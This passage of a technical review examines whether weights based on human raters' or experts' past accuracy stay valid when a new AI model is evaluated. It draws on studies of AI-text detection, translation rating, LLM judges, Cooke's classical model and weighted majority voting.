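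There is also evidence for transfer here. Raters 1, 4 and 5 never got fewer than 50 articles right, and the majority verdict of the five was wrong on only one article in 300. An evaluator who had used the GPT-4o batch to choose these five over the other four would have had an excellent panel for every later batch. The other four did not judge the later batches, but they were close to chance on the first. The first batch was useful for telling good raters from those who were nearly guessing, though not for ranking the good ones.

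Russell and colleagues had only five raters, so their results cannot show how common such reversals are. Recognising AI-written text is also a different skill from judging whether an answer is right, although both can depend on knowing a particular model's tendencies.

A larger study of the same skill, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), also found that one person's accuracy can vary greatly between models. Its 19 raters had experience of AI-generated text and were right 87.6% of the time on average across nine languages. One of them picked out the human-written article from pairs of Italian news articles. This rater was right 100% of the time when the other article came from GPT-4o and 99.7% of the time with Llama 3 405B, but 88% of the time with Anita, an Italian model and the smallest of the three.

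Arabic tweets showed the opposite pattern. The rater recognised 59% of the Levantine-dialect tweets written by Qwen2, a small model, as machine-written, but only 15% of those by GPT-4o. Most of the datasets had only one or two raters, so the study can't show whether the raters' ranking by accuracy changed with the model. Five raters judged the same Chinese texts, but they all scored 99% or 100%, so there was no ranking to compare.

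Translation studies mostly compare groups of raters. In the 2020 data of Freitag and colleagues, crowd workers and professional translators disagreed about which systems were best. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found a similar disagreement with newer and stronger systems. For the seven best English–Russian systems from WMT 2024 and one human translation, they compared WMT's original ratings with new ratings from 13 professional translators and from in-house raters who had advanced English but not necessarily any translation experience.

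| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Distinct groups by 0–100 scores | Distinct groups by error counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 | 4 |
| In-house | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 | 5 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 | 8 |

The last two columns show how many groups statistical tests could divide the eight sets of translations into. The professionals' ratings, measured by error counts, separated all eight sets.

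On the 0–100 scores, all three groups of raters put GPT-4, Online-G and Llama 3 70B in the last three places, in that order. They disagreed about the top five. Unbabel's system came second with the WMT raters, fifth with the in-house raters and fourth with the professionals. Only the professionals put the human translation first, by a tiny margin. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the WMT ratings could not reliably separate the top seven. But an evaluator who compared the groups only on the three weakest systems would have seen no sign that they disagreed about the strongest.

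Popov and colleagues also had three in-house raters score each segment instead of one. The averaged scores were more stable and slightly closer to the professionals' ranking, but they still separated only six groups.

Weights that favoured the professionals would be safe for any mix of errors if the professionals noticed everything that other raters noticed and more. They came close to this in the comparison with the WMT raters, marking 90% of the errors that the WMT raters had marked, while the WMT raters marked only 21% of theirs. The 90% is inflated, though, because the calculation counts as full overlap any segment in which the WMT raters marked nothing. The professionals marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house raters had marked. Either the in-house raters caught some errors that the professionals missed, or some of what the in-house raters marked was not an error.

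The professionals also had more time and a more detailed form, so their results do not reflect skill alone. The WMT and in-house raters used the same form, but the in-house raters took more than four times as long. The researchers did not follow individual raters from one set of systems to another, so the results show how groups of raters differ on strong systems but not whether the ranking of individual raters changes.

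### Changes in the raters themselves

On simple tasks that stay the same, raters seem to change very little. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million annotations that crowd workers made over three to nine months. The workers described images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change per worker, up or down |
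|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

These figures cover workers who completed at least 100 tasks. For writing questions and answers, the researchers also predicted each worker's final accuracy from the first five tasks. The average error was 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 if they predicted the overall average for everyone. Each task required 14 questions with answers, so five tasks provided 70 items. The prediction covered only workers who completed at least 200 tasks, and people who stay that long may be steadier than those who leave.

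Hata and colleagues measured workers' accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, so their measure is strictly a form of agreement. The difference between agreement and accuracy is probably small for these easy judgements, since the majority matched the researchers' own verdicts on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000 items.

In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues accepted or rejected the work of 1,134 people using a cutoff of either 70% or 96% accuracy on test items. Average accuracy was 93% to 95% under both cutoffs, whether or not workers could see the cutoff. Most workers who could see they were below the 96% cutoff stopped working. The stricter cutoff therefore changed who stayed on the panel more than how carefully people worked.

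Average accuracy differed between types of task. Twenty-five of the workers who had done at least 100 tasks had done all three types, but the researchers did not report whether the best workers on one type were also the best on the others. That comparison would have been more relevant to a change of model than stability on a fixed task.

Harder judgements are less repeatable. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 twice, a median of 23 days apart. Both times, each scientist rated the same human-written idea among six AI-generated ones, without being told that an idea would be repeated.

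The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual ratings changed much more, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. The scientists' priorities were more stable, since criteria such as originality and clarity counted for about as much in their overall ratings as before. The title describes the changes as drift, but with one repeated idea per scientist, it is hard to tell a lasting change in a person's standards from noise.

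Under the standard theory of test scores, noise of this size limits how strongly ratings can correlate with any fixed standard. With a reliability of 0.59, the correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.59}$, or about 0.77. A scientist with excellent judgement could therefore look mediocre on a short record.

Changing the raters' weights cannot correct a real shift that all of them share. If every rater became 0.44 points more lenient between two models, the new model would score 0.44 points too high under any set of weights. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to tune the program that selected the AI-generated ideas, and then tried to correct for such a shift. The second round's ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's rating. The correction is uncertain, so the second round's ideas may still have been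 better.

Raters who compared texts were more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and later rescored some pairs with the order reversed. Out of 24 repeated judgements of each kind, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point. When two different annotators scored the same pair, their scores differed by more than one point in 16–22% of cases. This suggests that some differences between raters are stable, which is necessary for weights to be worth reusing.

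### Trained AI judges

The most direct experiments on a change of model used AI judges. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge answers and then changed the models that wrote the answers. They divided nine models into a weak group, which got 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems right on the first attempt, and a strong group, which got 42–50% right. The judges saw two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to choose the right one.

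If $J_{\text{weak}}$ is a judge trained on weak models' answers, and the subscript of Acc shows whose answers it judges, the effect of the change is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

On the maths problems, all three judge models were less accurate on strong models' answers after training on weak models' answers, whichever of the three training methods was used. Some of this loss could arise because strong models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. But training on strong models' answers consistently made the judges more accurate on those answers, so at least some of the loss came from unfamiliarity. The reverse change was easier. On weak models' answers, judges trained on strong models' answers did about as well as judges trained on weak models' answers, or better.

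Automatic detectors with equal records on one batch of articles can perform very differently on another. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the commercial programs GPTZero and Pangram both caught every AI article in the GPT-4o batch. On the disguised o1-pro articles, Pangram's base version still caught 90%, but GPTZero caught only 47%.

These results don't settle how people would perform when the model changes. Singh and colleagues' judges had learned the task from the old models' answers and could not adapt during the test, whereas people bring other knowledge, can look things up and may notice a new pattern after a few examples. People also get tired and run out of time. More importantly, the researchers set out to measure how much accuracy each judge lost, not whether the better judges stayed ahead.

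### Old weights on a new model

None of these studies estimated human raters' weights on one model, applied them to another and compared the result with a simple average, and no other study that did so has been found. One reason may be a lack of persistent rater identifiers, without which nobody can follow a rater from the old model to the new one. Pandita and Welty (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that standard evaluations often lack these identifiers and collect only three to five ratings per item.

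The results of Russell and colleagues allow a rough test. Suppose an evaluator had used the GPT-4o, Claude and paraphrased batches as the raters' record, and then needed verdicts on o1-pro. Raters 1 to 5 had correctly judged 178, 157, 172, 167 and 172 of the 180 articles in those three batches. Weights proportional to accuracy above one half would be 0.22, 0.17, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.21.

| New batch | Mean accuracy, equal weights | Mean accuracy, old weights |
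|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| o1-pro, disguised | 83.3% | 82.9% |

The old weights made almost no difference and wouldn't have changed any majority verdict. No two of the five raters together held more than 43% of the weight, so any three could outvote the other two.

If the evaluator had used the same record more strictly and relied only on Rater 1, who ranked best, 10 of the 60 verdicts on the disguised batch would have been wrong. The simple majority of all five raters made no mistakes on that batch.

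Keeping only the three raters with the best records (1, 3 and 5) would also have been worse than keeping all five. Rater 3 flagged none of the 30 disguised AI articles, so this panel would have flagged an article only if Raters 1 and 5 both did. Rater 1 flagged 27 and Rater 5 flagged 28, so the panel would have flagged between 25 and 27, whereas the majority of all five raters flagged all 30. The loss would have come mainly from including Rater 3, not from the panel's smaller size. A panel of Raters 1, 4 and 5 would have flagged at least 28, even though Rater 4 had a weaker record than Rater 3.

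This evidence comes from one panel, and most of the harm to the three-person panel comes from one person's sharp drop in performance. To learn how often old weights transfer, researchers would need many identifiable raters who judge outputs from both models, with correct answers known independently of the raters. They would also need a fair number of outputs, because with 100 from each model, the gap between raters who are right 90% and 80% of the time is only about two standard errors.

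## Tests of track-record weights for experts on new questions

For decades, researchers have tested weights based on past performance, but on experts rather than raters of AI outputs. In *expert elicitation*, analysts ask experts for numbers that nobody can measure before a decision is due, such as how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels. Many analysts weight the experts by how well they answered other questions. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that this assumes people who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on the questions of interest. An evaluator who reuses old weights makes much the same assumption about raters.

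### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed the best-known method, the *classical model*, in 1988. Analysts write a set of *calibration questions*, usually ten or more. The analysts know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For example, one US panel on foodborne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

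For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. The expert should believe that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the low number, a 50% chance for the middle one and a 95% chance for the high one. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$.

The expert's score for *statistical accuracy* depends on how closely the results match these probabilities. If $s_k$ is the share of true values that fell in interval $k$ over $M$ questions, the analysts calculate

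$$T = 2M \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The score is the probability of a $T$ at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right. The analysts approximate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Experts could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so they also receive a score for *information*. The analysts take the span of all the experts' numbers and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the fraction of that span covered by interval $k$, the information score for the question is

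$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

This score is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole span, and higher for one who concentrates it in a narrow range. The analysts average each expert's score over the questions.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The panel's combined answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. In the usual version, the analysts try every possible cutoff and keep the one that gives the combined answer the highest product of the two scores on the calibration questions.

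Suppose three experts answer ten questions about percentages from 0 to 100, and the true values fall evenly above and below the experts' middle estimates.

| Expert | Low, middle and high numbers | True values outside the range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30, 50, 70 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 79% |
| Y | 40, 50, 60 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 20% |
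| Z | 40, 50, 60 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.4% |

Information scores differ by a factor of about two and statistical accuracy scores by a factor of several hundred, so statistical accuracy largely decides the weights. A cutoff just above 0.10 would give X all the weight. Such results are common because most experts give ranges that are too narrow. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in older studies scored below 0.05.

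The model scores experts on how well they place their ranges rather than how close their estimates are to the truth. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same ranges on ten questions, except that one expert's middle number is exactly right on four of them. That expert scores lower, 0.39 compared with 0.83, because the model counts a true value equal to the middle number as falling in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane advise against drawing strong conclusions from differences between scores this high.

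### The dispute over held-out questions

Early tests of the classical model used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. As with weights fitted to reference items, this makes the weighted combination look better than it is. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and tested the model by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights and scoring the combined answer on the missing question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance-based weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If both methods were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would still win at least nine 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng later used a similar method in two analyses and found that performance weights were significantly better across 28 studies, but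 not across a larger set of 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. In his example, a coin lands heads five times in ten, and two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. If the experts are weighted by the probability they gave these results, each gets half the weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail raises the first expert's weight to 4/5 and lowers the combined chance of tails to 32%, although the removed tail is the result the test then asks them to forecast. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%. Over all ten removals, the weighted forecasts give the results about 1% of the probability that a constant 50% forecast would.

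The bias explains only part of the loss. On ten new tosses, again with five heads, the forecast from the lopsided weights would still give the results only half the probability that the 50% forecast gives them. Weights that move this far because of a single answer are too unstable to rely on, whichever test reveals the instability.

Colson and Cooke held out more questions at a time. They took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. For each study, they set performance weights using about 80% of the questions, scored the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Their index is the average product of statistical accuracy and information under performance weights, divided by the same average under equal weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification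 and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the analysis to 49 studies.

| Test | Studies in which performance weights won | Typical ratio of the products |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, 33 studies | 32 | 3.36 |
| Held-out questions, 33 studies | 26 | 1.44 |
| Held-out questions, 49 studies | 42 | 1.63 |

If the two methods were equally good, the probability of 26 or more wins in 33 studies would be about 0.001. But the typical advantage was much smaller on held-out questions than on the questions used to set the weights.

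Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the index despite lower statistical accuracy on held-out questions. In the 33 studies, their statistical accuracy was about 75% of the figure for equal weights, but their information score was about twice as high. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.5, close to the typical value in the table. Equal weights combine everyone's ranges into a wide one that usually contains the true value, while performance weights produce a narrower range that misses somewhat more often. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports that Clemen had found the same pattern. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much accuracy is worth giving up for a narrower range than about the results.

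Cooke and colleagues consider the loss in statistical accuracy modest. In the 49 studies, mean statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. But a study with ten calibration questions leaves only two for each test. If one of two true values falls outside its range, the score is still about 0.19, whereas if five of ten do, it is about 0.01. Such small tests obscure much of any difference in statistical accuracy, but they hardly affect the difference in information, which depends mainly on how wide the ranges are.

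Small tests do weaken the measurement equally for both methods, as Colson and Cooke note, but they still favor the method whose advantage lies in information. When Colson and Cooke held out half the questions, performance weights did better in 22 of the 33 studies, with a typical ratio of 1.28. They attribute the rise from 1.28 to 1.44 to setting the weights on more questions, though the smaller tests may explain part of it.

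An evaluator comparing models usually cares more about the middle estimate than the width of the range. Hanea and Nane say that equal weights often do well for middle estimates and that performance weights are better for describing uncertainty. Other results favour performance weights for both purposes. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and others in which the performance-weighted middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. The analysis reused the same experts and questions in many different splits of 62 studies, so its predictions are weaker evidence than 75 million independent ones would be.

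Cooke and colleagues also compared median estimates, apparently without holding out any questions. The plain average of the experts' medians typically had an error 65% larger than that of the performance-weighted distribution's median and 46% larger than that of the equally weighted distribution's median, so most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions rather than from weighting by performance. On the Salmonella question, the experts' medians averaged 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200. A few very high guesses can pull up an average without moving the median of a combined distribution much.

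### Whether differences between experts last

Performance weights can help only if the experts who did well were not just lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that each made-up expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If differences between experts were just noise, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that noise might be enough to explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies.

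This is strong evidence that an expert's accuracy persists from one question to the next within a session, but it does not establish that the accuracy persists for months or years. An expert who was ill on the day might do badly on every question, and the shuffling test could not distinguish that from a lack of skill. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if the differences come from something particular to the calibration questions, the results on held-out questions might not extend to the questions of interest.

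A five-year forecasting tournament organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, provides some support for track-record weights over a longer period. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used the records of more than 3,000 people to select a small group of "superforecasters", and won. Colson and Cooke count this as support for performance weights because the selection in effect gave 98% of participants a weight of zero. But winning alone doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

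Even when skill persists, a short record may not identify the best expert. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 of these questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that tests like these support the method in general but cannot validate the particular weights a study uses.

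### Calibration questions with a common cause

Calibration questions can be less informative than the same number of independent questions, because one event can affect several answers. One study of political violence asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. An unexpected worldwide rise in attacks could have made an expert miss all eight answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that the study's 21 questions were as informative as about 11 independent ones, or between 8 and 15 under other assumptions. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve this. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

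Such questions can make good experts score badly. In one of Calleo's simulations, with 30 related questions, 26% of experts whose probabilities were exactly right had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Reference items from a single AI model may have the same problem. A rater who doesn't know about a recurring flaw in the model's outputs can miss it many times, while knowing about that one flaw can make a rater look like an all-round expert.

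Calleo also tested whether the weights helped on new questions. Each simulated panel had eight experts, some of whom were biased or overconfident. The weights were set using 20 calibration questions and tested on another 40. Without a cutoff, the weighted combination's error was 13–19% lower than with equal weights. With an optimised cutoff, the error ranged from about 6% lower to 1% higher.

The optimised cutoff gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, so the panel lost most of the benefit of averaging. Weights without a cutoff still favoured the better experts but effectively kept three or more of them. Russell and colleagues also found that relying only on the rater with the best record was worse than a majority vote. Correcting the scores for the relationships between questions did not improve the weights on new questions, but it made the scores fairer to individual experts.

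The simulation's results for weights without a cutoff are more encouraging than a real change of model would justify. The new questions had new answers, but each simulated expert kept the same bias and degree of overconfidence, so the old record was bound to remain relevant.

### People chosen by screening tests

Psychologists have tested selection on a task closer to checking AI outputs. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, 114 students did a simulated passport-checking task. For each of 80 applications, they compared the applicant's photograph with four similar faces chosen by software and judged whether any showed the same person. They also took two standard face tests and rated their own ability. A week later, they did the passport task again with new faces.

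| Measure in the first week | Correlation with the passport task a week later |
|---|---|
| Passport task with other faces | 0.60 |
| Glasgow Face Matching Test | 0.46 |
| Cambridge Face Memory Test | 0.41 |
| Self-rated ability | 0.41 |

Performance on the same task with different faces was the best predictor. Tests of closely related skills predicted less well, and one did no better than asking people how good they were. This difference may partly be because both standard tests were too easy to separate the best people.

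The researchers then selected the students whose average score in the first week, including the passport task, was at least one standard deviation above the mean. This group got 77.9% of the second week's applications right, compared with 70.5% for all students. The gain is useful but modest. Many of the people selected by the different criteria were below average in the second week.

Averaging several people's answers helped more. The researchers measured how well ratings separated matching from non-matching faces on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individuals averaged 0.873, the averaged ratings of three unselected people reached 0.941, and those of three people selected by their scores reached 0.963. An organisation that can collect three judgements per case therefore gets most of the improvement without selecting raters, though selection adds a little.

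Some teams did better than their members' individual accuracy would predict, and to some extent these were the same teams in both weeks. But this pattern disappeared when the researchers used a measure that ignores how readily people say "match". They suggest that teammates with opposite biases corrected each other. A severe rater and a lenient one could balance each other in the same way.

### How far the questions can change

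Held-out calibration questions are new only in a limited sense. The same analysts wrote them about the same field as the training questions, and the same experts answered them in the same format. Colson and Cooke's splits also mix all the kinds of question in a study, so the training and test questions are alike on average. A new model's flaws may not resemble the old model's. In the earlier example of visible and hidden errors, the old weights would pass a test on held-out outputs from the old model, where visible errors also dominate, but would still do harm on the new model.

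In expert elicitation, calibration questions sometimes have to come from a neighbouring subject. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite in an oyster species where nobody had yet observed its effects. The analysts had to use calibration questions about the same parasite in another oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. A new AI model can pose a similar problem if it makes a familiar type of error in an unfamiliar kind of output, or the reverse. Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring fields, and they see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

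Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, also leave for future research how distant calibration questions can be from the target questions before they stop predicting performance. In their study, 58 people in eight groups answered 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Some versions of performance weighting gave more informative combined answers than equal weights, with about the same statistical accuracy. But the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, and they stress that performance weights are not guaranteed to help.

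Panels of AI models give slight evidence that weights should depend on the subject. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) had language models give probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice exam questions. They weighted each model by the probabilities it had given to the right answers on a fifth of the questions. For a mixed panel of seven models, separate weights for each subject gave 94.3% accuracy on one set of exams, versus 93.3% for a single weight per model and 92.1% for equal weights. For a panel of three similarly strong models, the three methods were within half a percentage point of each other on those exams. As in the expert studies, the calibration and test questions came from the same subjects.

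Analysts who consult experts about the distant future rarely learn the true answers, so they test their weights on calibration questions. Evaluators of AI models can often find out whether a new model's answer was right by running a program or looking up a fact. They could therefore test old weights directly on a sample of the new model's outputs, at least for flaws that someone knows how to check.

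Feedback can also change how useful an old record is. Analysts using the classical model may show experts their results on the calibration questions before asking the questions of interest. In the reef study, people's judgements improved after they saw one another's estimates, discussed them and revised their own. Raters who learn which of a new model's flaws they missed may improve too. Their old weights would then be out of date, and the raters who had learned the most could be the most underweighted.

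## Weighting judgements in small groups

Rating panels often have three to five members, and many give yes/no verdicts. Mathematicians and psychologists have studied how groups of that size should combine their votes, and how people combine them when they have to do it through discussion.

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a simple majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that voters are more often right than wrong, and that they err independently. If every rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%.

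If raters are each right less than half the time, the theorem reverses, and adding raters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of three raters who are each right 40% of the time is right 35% of the time, and a majority of five only 32%. The theorem also requires raters to judge independently, which is a strong requirement. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues note in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (2012) that real groups often violate it, and that this helps explain why they fail more often than Condorcet's result suggests.

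Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, add that a result about ever larger crowds means little for a handful of experts. Simple majority may also not be the best rule if the evaluator knows each member's accuracy.

### The best weights for yes/no votes

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the best rule in 1982. Suppose half of all outputs are acceptable, and raters A, B and C are right with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, whether or not the output is acceptable. A accepts an output, and B and C reject it. These votes have the probability

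$$p_A(1-p_B)(1-p_C)$$

if the output is acceptable, and

$$(1-p_A)\,p_B\,p_C$$

if it is not. The evaluator should choose the verdict that makes the votes more probable. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

$$\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} \Big/ \left(\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}\cdot\frac{p_C}{1-p_C}\right)$$

so the evaluator should side with A if A's odds of being right exceed the product of B's and C's odds. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the rule becomes a weighted vote with the weights

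$$w_r = \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}$$

A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, reversing consistently wrong answers makes them right.

Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption, since an evaluator can estimate from data how common each answer is. If 90% of outputs are acceptable, the evaluator adds log 9, or 2.20, to the total weight for acceptance.

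Now let A, B and C have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. A outweighs the other two together, who have 1.25, so the best rule is to follow A alone. That rule is right 80% of the time. The simple majority is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are:

$$0.336 + 0.224 + 0.144 + 0.084 = 0.788$$

The best possible weights therefore improve on the simple majority by only 1.2 percentage points. The two rules differ only when A disagrees with both B and C, which happens on 18% of outputs, and A is right in 53% of those cases.

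With three raters, any positive weights produce either the simple majority verdict or one rater's verdict, apart from ties. *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups* (Katsikopoulos and King, 2010) shows that following one expert is optimal if accuracies are "skewed", meaning that the expert's odds of being right exceed the product of everyone else's. The simple majority is optimal if accuracies are "flat", so that any majority outweighs the minority. In simulated groups of 3 to 15 animals, the best member beat the majority when average accuracy was 50%, and the two were equal when it was 90%. But accuracy varied widely within these groups, and in the basic model the animals always knew which of them was the expert.

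### When the accuracies change

Suppose a new model reverses the raters' order of accuracy, so that A, B and C now have accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. This could happen if A is good at spotting visible errors and C at spotting hidden ones. An evaluator who still follows A is right 60% of the time. The simple majority is still right 78.8% of the time, because swapping accuracies between raters doesn't affect it.

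The old weights gained 1.2 points on the old model but lose 18.8 on the new one. The gain was small because A was right only slightly more often than the other two raters when A disagreed with both. After the reversal, A disagrees with both on 26% of outputs and is right in only 14% of those cases. If the order must either hold or reverse completely, the old weights are worth using only if the chance of a reversal is below 6%.

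A slight decline in A's accuracy is enough to make the majority more accurate than A alone. With B and C at 70% and 60%, A must be right more than 77.8% of the time to justify following A when both others disagree with A. An evaluator would need about 1,300 reference items for an accuracy of 80% to be two standard errors above that threshold.

The asymmetry shrinks when raters differ more or when the panel is larger, as the last two rows of this table show.

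| Accuracies on the old model | Simple majority, either model | Log-odds weights, old model | Same weights, order reversed | Chance of reversal at which the methods tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 6% |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 22% |
| 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6 | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.748 | 13% |

With a best rater at 0.9, the old weights gain 6.6 points if the order holds and lose 23.4 if it reverses, so the loss is about 3.5 times the gain instead of 16 times. A complete reversal is probably also less likely when the raters are so far apart. Wrong weights do less damage on the panel of five, where no rater decides alone. The weighted vote differs from the simple majority only when the best rater and either the second or the third oppose the other three.

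The base rate can matter more than the weights. If 90% of outputs are acceptable, the base rate contributes 2.20 towards acceptance, and the three raters' weights add up to only 2.64. The most accurate rule is then to reject an output only if all three raters reject it, for either order of accuracies. However, all three reject a flawed output only 34% of the time. An evaluator who considers a missed flaw worse than a false alarm would require fewer votes for rejection, and the raters' relative weights would then matter again.

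### Accuracies estimated from a record

The log-odds rule assumes that the evaluator knows the raters' accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich study the case where the evaluator has only a record in which rater $r$ answered $k_r$ of $m_r$ items correctly, so that the estimated accuracy is $\hat p_r = k_r/m_r$. They note that no rule for combining records and votes is best for all possible accuracies. A rule that gives A more weight does better if A really is the most accurate rater and worse if A's record was lucky, and the evaluator doesn't know which is true.

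Putting $\hat p_r$ into the log-odds formula works well with long records but badly with short ones. A rater with ten correct answers out of ten would get an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the gentler weight $\hat p_r - \tfrac12$ from earlier examples.

When accuracy is close to one half, the log-odds weight is about four times the gentle weight, so the two rules treat mediocre raters alike. They differ for very good raters: as accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the gentle weight rises from 0.40 to 0.49, while the log-odds weight rises from 2.2 to 4.6. The gentle rule therefore cannot take full advantage of an outstanding rater, but it also can't give overwhelming weight to one who happened to do well. In the three-rater example, the gentle weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so A exactly ties with B and C together.

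The gentle rule needs no minimum number of reference items, though its theoretical guarantees are useful mainly for large panels. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture from numerical searches that, when the accuracies are known, using the gentle weights instead of the log-odds adds at most 1/16, or about six percentage points, to the error rate.

They also simulated panels of five experts. In one simulation they chose accuracies for which the two rules differ greatly, and log-odds weights began to outperform the gentle ones at about 13 items per expert. In another they drew each accuracy at random between 0 and 1, and this took about 60 items per expert. Half of those experts were worse than guessing, so 60 may not apply to a screened panel.

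If the evaluator is willing to say beforehand which accuracies are plausible, a best rule does exist. It uses

$$\hat w_r = \log\frac{\alpha + k_r}{\beta + m_r - k_r}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like imaginary right and wrong answers. With one of each, ten out of ten gives a weight of 2.4 instead of infinity. The choice can decide who controls the panel. Suppose A, B and C got 8, 7 and 6 out of ten right. With one imaginary answer of each kind, A still outweighs the other two. With eight imaginary answers, 60% of them right, as in the software that Pullin and colleagues describe, B and C together outweigh A.

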